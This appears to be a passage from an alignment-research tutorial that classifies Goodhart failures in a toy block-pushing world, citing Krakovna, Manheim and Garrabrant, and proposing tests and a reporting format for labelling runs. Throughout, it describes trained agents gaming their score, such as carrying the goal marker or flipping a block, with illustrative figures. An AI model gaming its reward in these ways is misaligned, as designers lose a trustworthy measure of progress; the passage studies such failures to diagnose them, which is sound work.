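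Krakovna's quiz in Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* sorts such cases by whether the training data were incorrect and whether the agent acts competently towards some goal. If the data were incorrect and the agent is competent, Krakovna calls the failure specification gaming. If the data were correct, a competent agent shows goal misgeneralisation and an incompetent one shows capability misgeneralisation. The agent that pushes right received correct scores and competently pursues the wrong target, so its failure is goal misgeneralisation.

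A failure in which a trained system acquires its own objective can be called Goodhart if the training score is treated as a proxy for the test score. Krakovna and Kumar allow for something like this in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*. They place such failures among robustness problems, but say that one level down, they can take any of the four Goodhart forms. Plotting the test score against the amount of training shows whether optimisation made things worse. If a half-trained agent does better on the new board than a fully trained one, the plot at least has the shape of a Goodhart curve, which still needs explaining.

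**The agent that stops after ten squares** learned on a 10 × 10 board. On a 20 × 20 board, with the block starting in column 1 and the goal square in column 20, it pushes the block to column 11, 9 columns short. The score and the goal are therefore both 1, so they again agree. The score isn't extreme either, although the contributor called this case extremal.

The answer "it depends" from Krakovna's quiz fits here. The experimenter can put the goal square four columns from the block. If the agent pushes the block past the goal to the tenth square, it has probably learned to push ten squares, which is goal misgeneralisation. If it stops correctly at four but also stops after ten on longer routes, it probably lacks the capability.

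**Movable goal square.** In this example, the agent accidentally pushes the goal square away. The contributor called this causal Goodhart, which is right only if the score measures distance from the square's starting position. Suppose the block ends in column 10, where the square started, and the square is now in column 15. If the score uses the square's current position, the score and the goal are both 5, and the agent just made a mistake. If it uses the starting position, the score is 10 and the goal is 5. These two values always agreed until the agent moved the square, so this is causal Goodhart even if the push was an accident.

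The typology that Mateusz wrote up, based on a collaborator's ideas, draws the same distinction, based on why a learned causal diagram failed. In a transfer failure, the diagram was correct but the world changed before anyone used it. In a non-interference failure, the diagram was correct until the agent's own action made it wrong. The first two block-world cases look like transfer failures, and the causal version of the movable goal is a non-interference failure.

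One item in Krakovna's quiz is a block-stacking agent rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flips the block over instead of lifting it onto the blue one. The proxy rises without progress toward the goal, so it makes sense to ask which Goodhart variant the run shows.

### A version for each variant

Small changes to the block world produce all four variants. The board now has 20 columns, with the goal square in column 10 and the block in column 1, where the goal is 1. The numbers below are illustrative and follow from the rules given here, not from an experiment.

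- **Noisy sensor:** The agent compares ten plans, which would leave the block in columns 1 to 10. The sensor misreads each final distance by −3, 0 or +3 with equal probability, and the agent follows the plan with the lowest reading.
- **Long board:** The designers have only watched blocks in columns 1 to 10, where the column number equals 10 minus the distance. They use the column number as the score.
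- **Loose marker:** The score is 10 minus the distance from the block to a marker, which normally stands on the goal square. The agent can carry the marker, which is easier than pushing the block.
- **Rival:** The pusher can't lift the marker, but a second agent can. It wants the block in column 3 and knows how the score works.

| Version | Score | Goal with no change | Goal with exact sensor | Goal with block kept in columns 1–10 | Goal with marker bolted down | Goal with second agent frozen |
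|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor | 11.4 | 9.0 | 10 | 9.0 | – | – |
| Long board | 20 | 0 | – | 10 | – | – |
| Loose marker | 10 | 1 | – | 1 | 10 | – |
| Rival | 10 | 3 | – | 3 | 10 | 10 |

A dash means that the change doesn't apply to that version.

In the noisy version, the goal rises above the 5.5 that a random plan would average but falls short of the 10 that was available. If the sensor's error on a given plan were the same at every reading, averaging the readings would leave the goal at 9.0, and an experimenter might wrongly look for another mechanism.

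The loose marker shows why the agent has to train again after each change. An agent that has learned to fetch the marker might keep tugging at it once it is bolted down and never push the block. The goal would stay at 1, as if the marker had nothing to do with the failure. But the score would drop from 10 to 1, so proxy and goal would agree again. This is why both the score and the goal need to be recorded after each change.

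Bolting down the marker or freezing the rival repairs the rival version, because the rival works by moving the marker. Manheim and Garrabrant say that an agent can cause adversarial Goodhart by creating an extremal effect, worsening a regressional one or intervening causally. Bolting down the marker therefore identifies the mechanism, while freezing the rival shows that the rival is using it.

Hiding the metric from an adversarial rival should restore the goal only partly, because the rival can still guess. Suppose a lamp also stands on the goal square, and the rival can carry only one of the two objects and doesn't know which one the score uses. It will guess right half the time, so the goal will average 6.5. If the experimenter then announces that the score uses the lamp, a real adversary should start moving the lamp.

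### When two mechanisms act together

Manheim and Garrabrant warn that the variants often occur together, and the effects of removing them don't simply add up. Suppose the long board also has the noisy sensor, and the agent can choose any final column from 1 to 20. Its average goal is:

| | Noisy sensor | Exact sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Any column | 1.0 | 0 |
| Columns 1–10 only | 9.0 | 10 |

Fixing the sensor improves the result if the block has to stay in columns 1 to 10, but makes it worse if the block can go anywhere, because with a working sensor the agent reaches the far wall every time. An experimenter who tested only the noise on the full board would rightly conclude that it protected the goal there, but would miss the regressional error.

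One mechanism can also hide another completely. Suppose the rival puts the marker in column 3, but the pusher can now carry it too and brings it back to the block in column 1. The goal is then 1. Freezing the rival leaves it at 1, because the pusher still fetches the marker. Stopping the pusher from carrying the marker raises the goal only to 3. Doing both raises it to 10.

Four possible changes give 16 combinations, few enough to test on a small board. Testing each change alone, then making all four and undoing them one at a time, takes fewer runs. In the last example, undoing the freeze would lower the goal from 10 to 3, which would reveal the rival that the first test missed.

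A failure that persists after all four changes may have a cause outside the list, or one of the changes may not have worked. For instance, an agent that can't move the marker may still be able to cover the sensor.

### Disagreements about the labels

Even with complete results, people may disagree about what to call a failure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* expresses doubt that the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law, and favors keeping the name for failures that go beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect proxy. Mateusz's post similarly counts a result as a Goodhart failure only if learning it shows us that we should have acted differently. In the normal random-function testbed, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best available policy, so a disappointing result wouldn't count.

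This restriction on the word seems reasonable, but the measurement is worth keeping. Whatever the loss is called, an exact sensor still improves the average result in the noisy block world by one square.

The same author finds "adversarial" a useful category but too broad, and suggests dividing it by what is wrong with an agent's incentives. The wrong behaviour may earn the best possible score, or the incentives may be bad only locally, like a tax rule that penalises people just above a threshold. Another group would cover corrupted information, such as earnings that executives inflate to get a bonus. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already said the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work.

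Fronsdal's more basic criticism is that earlier models mix mechanisms with processes. In the rival's case, "causal" describes how the score went wrong and "adversarial" describes who made it go wrong, so both labels apply. Recording the two separately avoids having to choose between them.

Choosing a variant is hard even for one person. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* applies the four labels to a single proxy, agreement as a sign of good reasoning. Power is the difficult case, because people tend to agree with whoever has it. The post first labels this case adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again.

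The tests would at least separate two reasons staff might agree with a manager, though both may apply in the same office. If staff agree because they know agreement wins favour, hiding that metric from them should make them agree less. If they defer to anyone in charge, hiding it will change little, but taking away the manager's authority should reduce their agreement.

The author also felt that many of the causal examples could move back to regressional, but didn't know why. The post draws the border between regressional and extremal at the limit of ordinary experience, which the author admits is a fact about people and not about the mathematics. A reader proposed instead that a signal is regressional if it fails as soon as someone optimises it, and extremal if it works for a while first. The reader's regressional example was an empty email inbox, which is a decent sign of finished work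 until its owner sets up a filter to delete all incoming mail.

By the coach's check, the filter is an example of causal Goodhart, because an inbox whose owner has answered everything has the same proxy value, and in that case the work is finished. The reader's definition also fails when the noise is normally distributed, because the proxy then keeps working however hard the optimiser searches.

Krakovna and Kumar were also unsure about the border between regressional and extremal Goodhart. They class a poor choice of formalism as regressional, but thought the formalism could differ systematically from the goal and cause extremal effects.

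Newer work is still changing the definitions. Belenky and colleagues call a failure extremal if, past some threshold, more optimisation leads to worse results on the goal. Because that definition is based on the outcome, it would include the losses from heavy-tailed errors in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They also give an adversarial example with no second agent, in which a model that has learned to be agreeable goes along with ambiguous requests. They treat the training signal as the adversary. Someone using the checklist would label both cases differently, even if they agreed about what happened.

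### What to publish with the label

For this reason, a paper that labels a run should publish the test results alongside the label. For the loose marker, the entry could be:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Label | Causal Goodhart, by metric manipulation |
| Regulator | The designer, with the pusher as a tool |
| Before optimisation | Score 1, goal 1 |
| After optimisation | Score 10, goal 1 |
| Undisturbed runs with a score of 10 | Goal 10 |
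| Block kept in columns 1–10, agent retrained | Score 10, goal 1 |
| Marker bolted down, agent retrained | Score 10, goal 10 |
| Not tested | Sensor noise (the sensor is exact), second agent (there is none) |

The entry for a real run should also give the number of runs and the spread of their results, because a change that repairs one run in five is weak evidence. It should list "not tested" separately from "no effect", since a missing test can't rule out a variant.

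Someone who counts the pusher as a rewarded agent can relabel this failure a cobra effect without repeating the experiment. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests testing the taxonomy by sorting a large collection of known failures into it. Entries like this one would let several people do the sorting independently and make it easier to see whether they disagreed about the evidence or only about the terms.
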